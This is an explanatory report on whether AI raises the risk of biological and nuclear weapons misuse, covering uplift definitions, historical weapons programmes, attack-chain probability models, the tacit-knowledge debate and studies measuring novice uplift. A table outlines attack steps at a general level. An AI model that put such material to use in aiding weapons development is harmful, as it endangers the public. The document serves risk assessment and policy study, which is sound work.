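# AI misuse for biological and nuclear weapons, and whether the transition to advanced AI can survive it

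## The threat and the terms needed to discuss it

The misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for biological and nuclear weapons is the deliberate use of AI by individuals, groups or governments to obtain, improve or use these weapons, which can kill very large numbers of people. Biological weapons cause disease through viruses, bacteria or toxins from living things. Nuclear weapons release the energy of atomic nuclei in an explosion. AI companies, security services and academic researchers have studied both dangers, but have written far more about the biological one.

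The worry is mostly about timing. AI may put mass-casualty weapons within reach of more people before defences improve to match, so that a society suffers terrible harm before it gets most of the benefits of advanced AI, including better defences. Even someone who believes that AI will favour defenders in the long run can fear the years before then. The AIxBio Global Forum (2025), an expert group on AI and the life sciences, says in a statement that AI could speed up vaccine development and outbreak detection, but that it also raises the risk of a deliberate or accidental release that could end in a global biological catastrophe.

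### Terms

The *transition* is the period in which AI goes from assisting people to matching or exceeding them in most work, and societies adjust to it. Surviving it means, roughly, that civilisation is intact at the end or able to recover.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year is ordinary a year or two later. Dangerous abilities in general-purpose AI tend to appear at the frontier first, which gives governments and companies some warning before those abilities become common. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has released its parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer cannot take the model back or monitor what people do with it.

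*Dual-use* describes knowledge or tools that serve both beneficial and harmful ends, as much of biology does. *Remarks by Dr. Liz Sherwood-Randall, Assistant to the President for Homeland Security* (2024) gives the example of scientists who built a whole virus from scratch in 2017. A method of that kind can help vaccine researchers, but it can also help someone who wants to use a virus to cause harm.

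*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the other resources they would have, usually the internet. The comparison matters because a chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have found adds nothing. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, makes this case in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), and measures its models against internet access for that reason. In its simplest form:

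uplift = (chance of success with AI) − (chance of success without it)

In a hypothetical example, one beginner in a hundred can finish a laboratory task with the internet alone, and three in a hundred can do it with both the internet and AI. The uplift is two percentage points, or a tripling. Both descriptions are correct but leave very different impressions, so a claim about uplift is hard to interpret without the starting figure. Uplift also depends on the person, because a model may greatly increase what a *novice* (someone with little or no laboratory training) can do and add almost nothing for a specialist who already knew the answer.

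People sometimes use "uplift" more loosely. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), in an account of expert discussions, applies "AI uplift" to any AI-driven improvement in biological capability. It also reports that gaps in testing and data make it hard to set credible baselines. This is a serious problem for the whole subject, because uplift can't be measured without a baseline.

### Who might do it, and what could change

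The lone individual, the organised group and the state differ in what they lack, and so in what AI could give them.

A lone individual usually has little money and no colleagues to fill gaps in skill, but also few people around who might notice or talk. An organised group, such as a terrorist network or a violent sect, can divide the work and pay for equipment, but every extra member is a possible informant. A state has laboratories, trained staff, legal cover and years to spend, so it least needs a chatbot's help with the basics. It also has cities and a government to lose if its victims retaliate.

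AI could increase the danger from biological and nuclear weapons by letting more people do what some experts can already do, or by leading to weapons worse than any that exist now.

Widening access is dangerous because it can raise the expected number of people who are both able and willing to carry out a catastrophic attack. Suppose that ten thousand people could carry one out, and that one person in a million would want to. The expected number of such people is then 0.01, so there is probably nobody. If AI raised the number of able people to ten million, the expected number would be ten. Nobody knows the real values, and the calculation only works if willingness is as common among the newly able as among everyone else. It may be less common, or it may be more common because nobody screens the general public the way employers and colleagues watch trained scientists. Still, the example illustrates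 why many analysts worry more about beginners than about experts, even though any given expert is far more capable.

AI could also help people make worse weapons, but this is mostly a concern about people who already have training, because a beginner could not build an ingenious design. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded American body, distinguishes the two technologies involved. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can give technical guidance. Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules or genomes, can help engineer molecules that never existed in nature. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) reports that researchers have already used models of this type to generate a significantly modified virus, though the virus infects bacteria, not people.

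Some dangers belong under both headings. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security counts AI that would make it much easier to bring back dangerous extinct viruses among the harms most important to govern. Specialists may already be able to do some of that work, so AI would be widening access, but the result would be a disease that nobody currently faces.

### Why biology and nuclear weapons

AI can help with many crimes, and fraud and hacking are far more common than attempts at mass killing. Biological and nuclear weapons get separate treatment because their worst case is so severe.

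A contagious agent can spread far beyond where it is released, unlike most weapons, because each infected person can infect others. The final toll therefore depends little on how much the attacker released. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, is a natural example. It had reached nearly every country by March 2020, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard University, and the World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021. The equipment for biological work is also modest by the standards of weapons programmes, and much of it is common in hospitals and universities.

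According to Anthropic, the cost and difficulty of getting supplies acted for decades as a "passive" defence that no one had to plan or pay for. Cheaper synthetic genetic material and standardised laboratory kits have weakened that defence. If materials matter less, the know-how that AI provides matters more. Even so, the company classes the danger as low probability and high impact, and says that its staff disagree about its size.

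Contagion also deters most governments and most groups with political aims, because an attacker cannot control whom an epidemic infects, and it may kill his own family, supporters or countrymen. This risk does less to deter someone who wants the world to end or who has not thought it through.

A nuclear weapon does immense damage at once and in one place. The two bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people, and many later weapons are far more powerful. The main barrier to nuclear terrorism is physical. Every nuclear explosive needs fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium, which is scarce, very hard to make and usually under guard, and a chatbot cannot supply it. Some states can make it and already have large arsenals, so for nuclear weapons the more pressing issue may be how AI affects governments' decisions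 to use them.

### The historical record

The largest known biological weapons programme belonged to the Soviet Union. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bars countries from making, obtaining, stockpiling, transferring or using such weapons, as EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) summarises it. The Soviet Union signed, and within about two years set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that secretly worked on weapons. Estimates put Biopreparat's workforce in the tens of thousands and that of the whole Soviet programme at around 60,000. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in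 1989.

Groups outside government have done much less. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in Oregon, hoping to swing a local election; 751 people fell ill and none died. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with thousands of members, a lot of money and several trained scientists, had much larger ambitions. It tried repeatedly in the early 1990s to make and release biological agents, but these attempts caused no known deaths. The sect then turned to chemical weapons, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 14 people, the last of whom died in 2020.

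In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 more fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before any trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, a trained insider carried out the deadliest biological attack in modern American history.

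Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Together they hold roughly 12,000 warheads. No state has used one in war since 1945, and no terrorist group is known to have acquired one.

This is somewhat reassuring, because few groups or states have had both the ability and the wish to kill indiscriminately. The Soviet Union could have waged biological war but never did, and Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill indiscriminately, but its biological attacks failed.

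A few decades without nuclear terrorism rule out less than people tend to assume. Suppose the chance of an attack had been the same each year since 1945, and independent of other years. About 80 years without one would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, with a yearly chance as high as 3.7 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in the next 20 years would be slightly better than even. The 3.7 percent figure is an upper limit, not a best guess, and the difficulty of getting fissile material is good reason to think the true figure is much lower. The absence of past attacks adds only slightly to that reassurance.

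None of the attacks used an agent that spreads readily from person to person, so they are poor evidence of how a deliberate epidemic, the outcome people fear most, would unfold. Secrecy also hides part of the record. Biopreparat ran for about fifteen years before outsiders understood it, and a small group that gave up early may have left no trace.

The larger difficulty is that every case comes from a world without capable AI, and the argument is that AI changes the conditions. The case of Aum Shinrikyo, for example, can be read in two ways. A sceptic would say that money, scientists and years of effort were not enough, so information cannot have been the main obstacle. That fits the view, which CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, attributes to the less worried experts, that building, storing and spreading a biological weapon is far more complex than most people realise. Someone more worried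 would say that the sect's scientists lacked experience in the relevant work, including tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions convey poorly, and that a patient expert adviser could have supplied what they were missing. Evidence about how much AI helps people doing laboratory work can at least partly settle this disagreement, which the history alone cannot.

### How official concern grew

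Governments took up the matter in 2023. An American executive order of 30 October called for an assessment of how AI could increase biological risk, and within days the countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England named misuse among the dangers of frontier AI. In May 2024 Sherwood-Randall, then the White House's homeland security adviser, warned that a wide range of actors might come to design novel biological threats, while defences remained slow and focused on older ones. By July 2025, according to Anthropic, every safety framework that a frontier developer had published mentioned biological risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a regular scientific review commissioned by the summit, records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help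 to novices who wanted to make biological weapons. In September 2026 *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 percent of whom thought that AI already meaningfully raised the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or would within two to three years. On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the director general of Britain's domestic security service MI5, gave the subject a prominent place in his annual speech on threats to the country.

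Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that McCallum's greatest worry about AI misuse was that terrorists would use it to make biological weapons, perhaps with pathogens that do not exist today. He said this had not happened yet, but he was concerned that without effective guardrails, "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift in the AI era" (CNN, *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats*, 2026). MI5 has caught would-be attackers who used AI in more ordinary ways, to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods.

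McCallum's speech is weak evidence of what AI can do, because he publishes none of the intelligence behind it and his job is to look for threats. It is better evidence of how seriously the British government takes the possibility. McCallum seems to have anticipated this doubt. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that he described himself as "not easy to alarm". He also announced a new AI Threat Assessment Centre at MI5, whose assessments are meant to "separate the bluster from the realities".

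## The steps between intent and mass harm, and where AI could help

A biological attack requires a series of tasks, and an attacker who fails at one of them usually fails altogether. Someone has to want to attack, make a plan, acquire materials, produce the agent, test it and release it, all without the authorities finding out. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a policy guide from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides this process into planning and design, followed by physical execution. The division matters for AI because a chatbot produces text, so it can help directly with planning but can help with physical work only by advising the person doing it.

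| Step | Main obstacle | Help that AI could give |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Motive: very few people want mass death | Feeding a grievance, or making an attack look feasible |
| Planning | Knowledge | Finding and explaining published information, pointing out mistakes |
| Acquiring materials | Money, and suppliers' checks on orders and customers | Advice on organising a project, but not the goods themselves |
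| Production | Practical skill and equipment | Explaining procedures, working out why something failed |
| Testing | Skill, time, facilities and real-world data | Analysing results once someone has them |
| Release | Technical skill, much more for some agents than for others | Planning and technical advice |
| Escaping detection | Secrecy, for as long as the project lasts | Replacing colleagues who might talk |

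Intent and detection are hard to place in a sequence because both depend on the other steps. People are more likely to attempt something that looks possible, so a tool that makes the later steps easier may also lead to more attempts. An attacker can be detected at any point, and each extra month or accomplice makes detection more likely. AI could reduce the need for both. It could also expose an attacker, because a company that runs a chatbot can monitor what people ask it, unless the attacker uses an open-weight model.

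### How the chances multiply

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a model of this chain to find out who poses the greater danger: the many people with few resources or the handful with a lot. The basic arithmetic of such a model is:

expected attacks per year = people with access × share who try in a year × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of getting through one step, and "people with access" are those who could get the necessary tools and information.

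To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that ten million people have access and one in a million tries each year, which makes ten attempts a year. Each attempt has to pass four steps, with chances of 50, 50, 10 and 1 percent. Multiplied together, these give a 0.00025 chance of success per attempt, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.0025 a year, or one in 400 years. If AI raises the third step from 10 to 50 percent, the expected number rises fivefold, to one in 80 years. Any single attempt is still very unlikely to succeed (about 1 chance in 800), because the chance of passing the fourth step is still 1 percent. Even if AI made the other three steps certain, 99 attempts in 100 would fail at the fourth.

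Even one attack in 80 years would be alarming if it could kill millions. The 1 percent step also limits only each attempt's odds of success, not the number of attempts.

A large enough pool of people can make up for very poor odds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a specialist who tries has a 20 percent chance of success and a beginner has a 0.1 percent chance. If there are 10,000 specialists and 100 million beginners, and members of both groups are equally likely to try, the beginners account for fifty times as many expected successes as the specialists.

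Sandberg and Nelson nevertheless conclude that if an attack happened, the culprit would probably be a powerful actor. They assume that powerful actors are much rarer than weak ones, following a power law, and that the chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve, close to zero for the weak and close to certain for the strong. Each added step therefore increases the weak actors' relative disadvantage. If a weak actor has a 10 percent chance at each step and a strong one 90 percent, then over six steps a weak actor succeeds once in a million tries and a strong one more than half the time. Even with 10,000 weak actors for every strong one, the strong would account for about 53 times as many successes. Over two steps, the chances are 1 percent and 81 percent, and the weak would account for more than 120 times as many successes as the strong. With these numbers, weak actors account for most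 successes in chains of up to four steps, and strong actors account for most in longer ones.

In Sandberg and Nelson's model, AI would matter most if it made a step nearly certain to succeed for everyone, which would in effect remove that step from the chain. They find that weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as the number of steps falls. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, places most of the risk with actors other than states. It argues that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available, and that AI could make it so. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Sandberg and Nelson's result that stronger actors pose more of the risk depends on a long chain, and the post anticipates a shorter one.

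### An attempt at real numbers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) fills in a model of this kind with estimates from case studies, expert interviews and a forecasting survey. Righetti works at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. He deliberately limits the scenario to up to five people, not directed by any state or terrorist organisation, who make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000.

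He estimates that about 89,000 people could currently engineer a virus, and that the chance of such an epidemic is about 0.15 percent a year. He then supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can do the laboratory work by ten percentage points and helps people draw up satisfactory attack plans. Without added safeguards, the number of capable people would grow to 981,000, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise to about 1 percent, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The death figures are averages over many possible years, nearly all of which would have no such epidemic.

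In this estimate, the pool of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes the added people are less willing to attempt an attack. He puts the share who would try in a given year at 0.3 in a million for biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience, and 0.03 in a million for science graduates. He doubles the graduates' figure in the AI scenario, but that still leaves them much less likely to try than the specialists. If both groups were equally willing, the estimated risk would be considerably higher.

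These figures are all too uncertain to rely on heavily. Righetti's 90 percent range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15 to 13 percent a year. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, reviewed the work and gave a median of 0.6 percent, up from 0.1 percent without AI. They made their estimates while reviewing his, so the agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. The model is more useful for locating disagreements, because someone who finds 1 percent absurd has to say which factor is too high and by how much.

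### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying success rates is correct only if each rate describes people who have already passed the earlier steps. Averages over all attackers can mislead. Suppose half of all attackers could complete all four steps and the other half could complete none. The average success rate at each step is 50 percent, and multiplying the four rates gives about 6 percent, but the true rate is 50 percent. Skill, money and patience tend to go together, so treating the steps as independent will often understate the chance that someone completes them all.

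AI can also raise the chance of success at several steps at once, because a general-purpose model can answer questions about all of them, while most laboratory tools help with one task. If AI raised the chance of success by half at each of five steps, the overall chance would be about 7.6 times as high, yet a small study of any one step could easily miss a 50% improvement. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that any single hard step blocks every attempt today, or that removing one would make an attack certain. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. Removing one slice raises the risk somewhat, and removing several multiplies it.

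The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) warns that an intelligent adversary looks for places where defences are weak and the damage would be great, so the probabilities change as defenders act. A success rate measured under one set of defences may therefore not hold once those defences change.

All this makes the simple formula look too optimistic. But a bottleneck that AI cannot ease would limit the total, however much the other steps improve.

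Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that testing is such a bottleneck. How well a new agent spreads depends overwhelmingly on the people, animals or environment it spreads in, and very little on its own design. Nobody can therefore work it out from the design, and an attacker would need tests under realistic conditions, which are slow, expensive and unreliable even for well-funded scientists. Montague thinks this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the ones before it. He adds that AI would not ease it, because what is missing is data and not intelligence. He concludes that only a well-resourced programme could produce a new agent with global consequences, and that one released without such tests would most likely fail to spread. (He also takes Sandberg and Nelson to be saying that weak actors make up most of the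 danger, which is nearly the reverse of their result.)

The enormous multiplier is a judgement unsupported by measurement. The argument also applies only to new agents, since the known ones have already been tested in nature. Montague replies that vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests already exist for a known disease, and that officials would recognise the emergency at once. He may be right, but safety would then depend on how well governments respond rather than on how hard the attacker's job is. Righetti includes a milder form of the same obstacle, giving an attack a 20 percent chance of growing into an epidemic, with or without AI.

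### Practical skill as the bottleneck

Historians of weapons programmes more often point to tacit knowledge. The best-known defender of this view is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Her paper *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how Soviet designers sent one of their weapons to a plant in Kazakhstan for production. The plant received samples and extensive written protocols, but its staff still could not make the weapon. They learned what they were missing only when a team of the original designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment and conditions then took three of the project's five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

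She explains this by dividing tacit knowledge into several kinds. Some belongs to individuals, who may not realise that one of their habits is essential. Some belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. No single person can hold all of it. A weapons project also needs different skills at different stages, and people who can fit the stages together, so help with the first stage is little evidence that the whole project will succeed.

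In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that a new Soviet institute staffed by leading virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists to train them. Veterans of the American programme, which started from nothing, told her it took them around two decades. She also recalls asking a Russian weapons scientist whether terrorists could make bioweapons. He first said it would be easy, but when she asked him to go through the process stage by stage, he thought of something else they would need to know at each stage, and eventually conceded that it was not so simple.

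Secrecy slows the learning further. A covert programme keeps its people apart, so someone with a problem may never meet the colleague who could solve it. Its leaders also value loyalty over competence. Ouagrham-Gormley says the South African programme, for example, put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities. AI might weaken this obstacle, since a person with a knowledgeable assistant has less need of colleagues, and someone working alone has no colleagues to keep secrets from. Ouagrham-Gormley would presumably answer that the assistant cannot supply what a team learns by working together.

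She objects more directly to the idea of AI as a tutor, arguing that a beginner cannot tell good advice from bad and that even perfect instructions do not give anyone practical skill. George Mason University (2024), summarising her interview, adds that new tools demand new expertise because they create new problems. She can also point to a poor record of prediction. Since the 1980s, people have expected new technology to put biological weapons within amateurs' reach. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014), a paper on what it calls the field's myths, traces one wave of this worry to a 2003 article that described the home molecular laboratory as "not far off".

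But unlike earlier tools, AI can respond to a user's questions and correct misunderstandings, which a written protocol cannot do. Anthropic expects a sufficiently advanced model to assist in real time and pass on know-how that a beginner could otherwise get only from experienced people. A user can describe what went wrong, send a photograph, try the suggested remedy and report back. This is closer than a manual to having an expert in the room, though still not the same.

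Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. Their first example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. From this and other cases, they list what a technical project needs to succeed, including only things a language model can put into words. They then questioned three 2024 models about a demanding virology task and report that all three gave accurate instructions and guidance.

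Neither example quite proves the point. The first involves chemicals, which behave more predictably than living things, and the unpredictability of living things is central to Ouagrham-Gormley's case. The second shows that the models could give correct advice, but not whether a beginner could have followed it. But AI models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the quality of their advice is unlikely to stop anyone.

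In or before January 2024, an interviewer asked Ouagrham-Gormley about a visual assistant that could check whether the cells in a dish were healthy. She doubted this was possible, because the technology would have to capture tacit knowledge, and she thought the process would always need a human somewhere. This now looks like the weakest part of her case. Models routinely accept photographs, and Anthropic reported in 2025 that, within a year, Claude had gone from scoring below leading experts to scoring comfortably above them on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. A good test score is still some way from rescuing a beginner's failed experiment, but it is hard to maintain that this kind of judgement can never be conveyed outside a laboratory.

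Other parts of her case are stronger. Advice can speed up the work of gaining physical dexterity, combining many stages into one working process and learning by trial and error, but it cannot replace that work. Her history also has a limit unrelated to AI. The Soviet and American programmes aimed to produce weapons that could be made in quantity, stored and delivered reliably. Someone who only wanted to start an epidemic would not need all of that, so the decades those programmes took may overstate the time required.

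A pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024 gives some direct evidence on how far a lack of tacit knowledge holds beginners back. Eight people tried basic laboratory tasks, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took their performance as a hint that tacit knowledge may be a smaller barrier than many believe, though eight people doing easy tasks is weak evidence. If beginners can manage without AI, they also have less to gain from it.

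### Were the threat models ever tested?

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic criticism of the early claims about AI and biology. It examines whether the field had a sound threat model, meaning an account of how a particular kind of AI would lead to harm, and whether anyone had tested it properly. It finds the research immature and often speculative on both counts.

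One review found four studies of chatbots. In the first, three groups of three or four students used language models to explore how to cause a pandemic, and the study concluded that the models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. It had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not measure uplift, meaning how much the models added. RAND, an American research institute, made that comparison with 45 participants and found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. OpenAI made it with 100 and also found no significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not publish the sample size or full methods. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in the last three studies, so they were not fully independent.

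Peppin and colleagues' deeper complaint was that all these studies looked at information and planning, and none they knew of connected better information to success at any later step. They asked researchers to study the whole chain of steps, including materials, skills and facilities, and to pay more attention to AI built specifically for biology. They wrote that dismissing the danger "would be irresponsible", but described harm from AI in biology as a future risk, not an immediate one.

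The finding of no significant uplift in planning has not lasted. By 2025, people with access to Claude Opus 4 were writing plans that scored much higher and contained far fewer critical failures than those of people with only the internet. A randomised trial that year also tested hands-on laboratory work, which met the demand for a larger and more realistic test. It compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet, 153 people in all, and found no significant difference in how many finished the core tasks. The sceptics' doubts have therefore held up better for physical work than for planning.

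No trial has followed the same people from a plan to a finished result under anything like an attacker's conditions. Study volunteers do not have to hide what they are doing, get past a suspicious supplier or find their own laboratory, and no ethical experiment could have them make and release a weapon. Anyone estimating the chain as a whole therefore has to combine measurements of a few steps with expert judgement about the others. Righetti does this openly in his model, and his ranges are wide. His estimate of the deaths from a single epidemic, for example, runs from 100,000 to 10 million.

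## How much AI helps people without laboratory training

The evidence on novices includes written tests, which are quick to repeat, and laboratory trials, which are slow and few. AI models now score higher than most specialists on the tests. Yet in the largest laboratory trial, novices with AI finished the main tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. Much of the dispute about untrained attackers is over why that happened and whether it would happen again with newer models.

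### Written tests

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025. Its questions cover practical work with viruses, especially troubleshooting experiments that have gone wrong. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a correct answer selects every true statement and no false one. Someone guessing at random would get about 6 percent of the four-statement questions right, and about one in a thousand of the ten-statement ones.

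*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert virologists averaged 22.2 percent. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues. Their score is low mostly because the marking is strict. OpenAI's o3 model still did far better. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 it outperformed 94 percent of the experts on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities.

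That result comes from a model working alone on questions written by experts. The 2024 RAND and OpenAI experiments, which Peppin and colleagues reviewed, did compare people with and without AI and found no significant difference, but they used much weaker models than o3.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the models of mid-2025. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 could program, and each usually did one long design or coding task, either with AI or without it. Participants using AI could put the same question to several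 models and compare the answers.

With AI, the novices' odds of a right answer (the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong) were 4.16 times as high, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times as many right answers. On the Virology Capabilities Test, accuracy rose from 5.1 to 27.7 percent, which put the novices above the experts' average. They also beat the experts on two of the three other task sets with expert scores.

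AI helped on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology design task, on which people scored 58 percent without AI and 53 percent with it, a difference too small to mean much. Everyone doing that task had received the main published paper on the subject. Zhang and colleagues think this meant people had to read information rather than search for it. If they are right, much of the uplift on the other tasks may have come from AI helping people find the right information. The task is weak evidence, though, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

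The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49 percent alone, while novices with AI scored 25 percent. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, but those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. On questions like these, novices would have done better to copy a good model's answer than to evaluate it themselves. The novices were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, those with AI were right only about 45 percent of the time, and those without it about 35 percent. A real project has no answer key, so a confident mistake could waste weeks.

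These results are limited because the written scores come from only ten people, however many questions each answered, and because participants knew whether they had AI. Zhang and colleagues also stress that 89.6 percent of those with AI had little difficulty with the models' safeguards, but they measured the share who gave no sign of difficulty, which is a weaker finding. Safeguards may have tightened since then. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* that he got refusals from nearly every model he tried when he asked AI agents to check the facts in his own review of this subject.

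Writing a workable laboratory procedure is a step closer to practice than answering questions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* summarises findings from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. With AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. AISI also reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", meaning hands-on work with living material or chemicals, when they have a language model. This second finding doesn't show that AI makes novices succeed more often, because some succeed without it.

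### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that also does biological research. Ten employees with no laboratory experience were asked to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a routine job that takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

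Chance could easily produce a gap like that. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, three or more of the four would be in the AI group about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the other group, but the attempts it describes add up to two. An expert also helped people who got stuck, which would tend to shrink any difference between the groups.

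The researchers' observations from the pilot are more useful than its statistics. In early trials with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but users complained that its long, detailed answers slowed the work down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that because such studies will rarely be large enough for firm statistics, they should focus on how AI helps or fails to help.

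*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. It offered 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours in total.

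The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants began with a warm-up exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid. They then had three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot multiply by itself. A final task involved measuring genetic material. Participants got a goal and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to find a method themselves and pick materials from a list that included useless ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

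The AI group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers had switched off their safety classifiers, separate models that block prompts or answers in a forbidden area, so blocking by classifiers cannot explain the result. All participants had taken a four-hour course in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, and so did five of the 76 without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

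| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, although the one for growing cells comes close. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, that difference is significant (80 percent succeeded with AI, against 63 percent without), and the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. This is the trial's best evidence that AI helped with hands-on work, but it is also the most favourable of several comparisons, so it deserves somewhat less weight.

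Hong and colleagues then looked at partial progress by dividing the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. At 21 of these steps, the share of people who completed the step was higher in the AI group. The steps are not independent evidence, because someone who does well early is counted again at every later step they reach, so an early lead can carry through a whole task. Using a statistical model that allowed for this, the researchers estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

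Finally, they pooled the results from all the tasks to estimate AI's effect on a typical task of this kind. Their best estimate was that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, and did it because so few people had finished the core tasks. The result suggests that AI helped modestly, but does not rule out that it slightly lowered the success rate.

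### What so few completions can rule out

There were only nine completions in all, and two more in the AI group would have given it the higher completion rate. The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The completion counts alone are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

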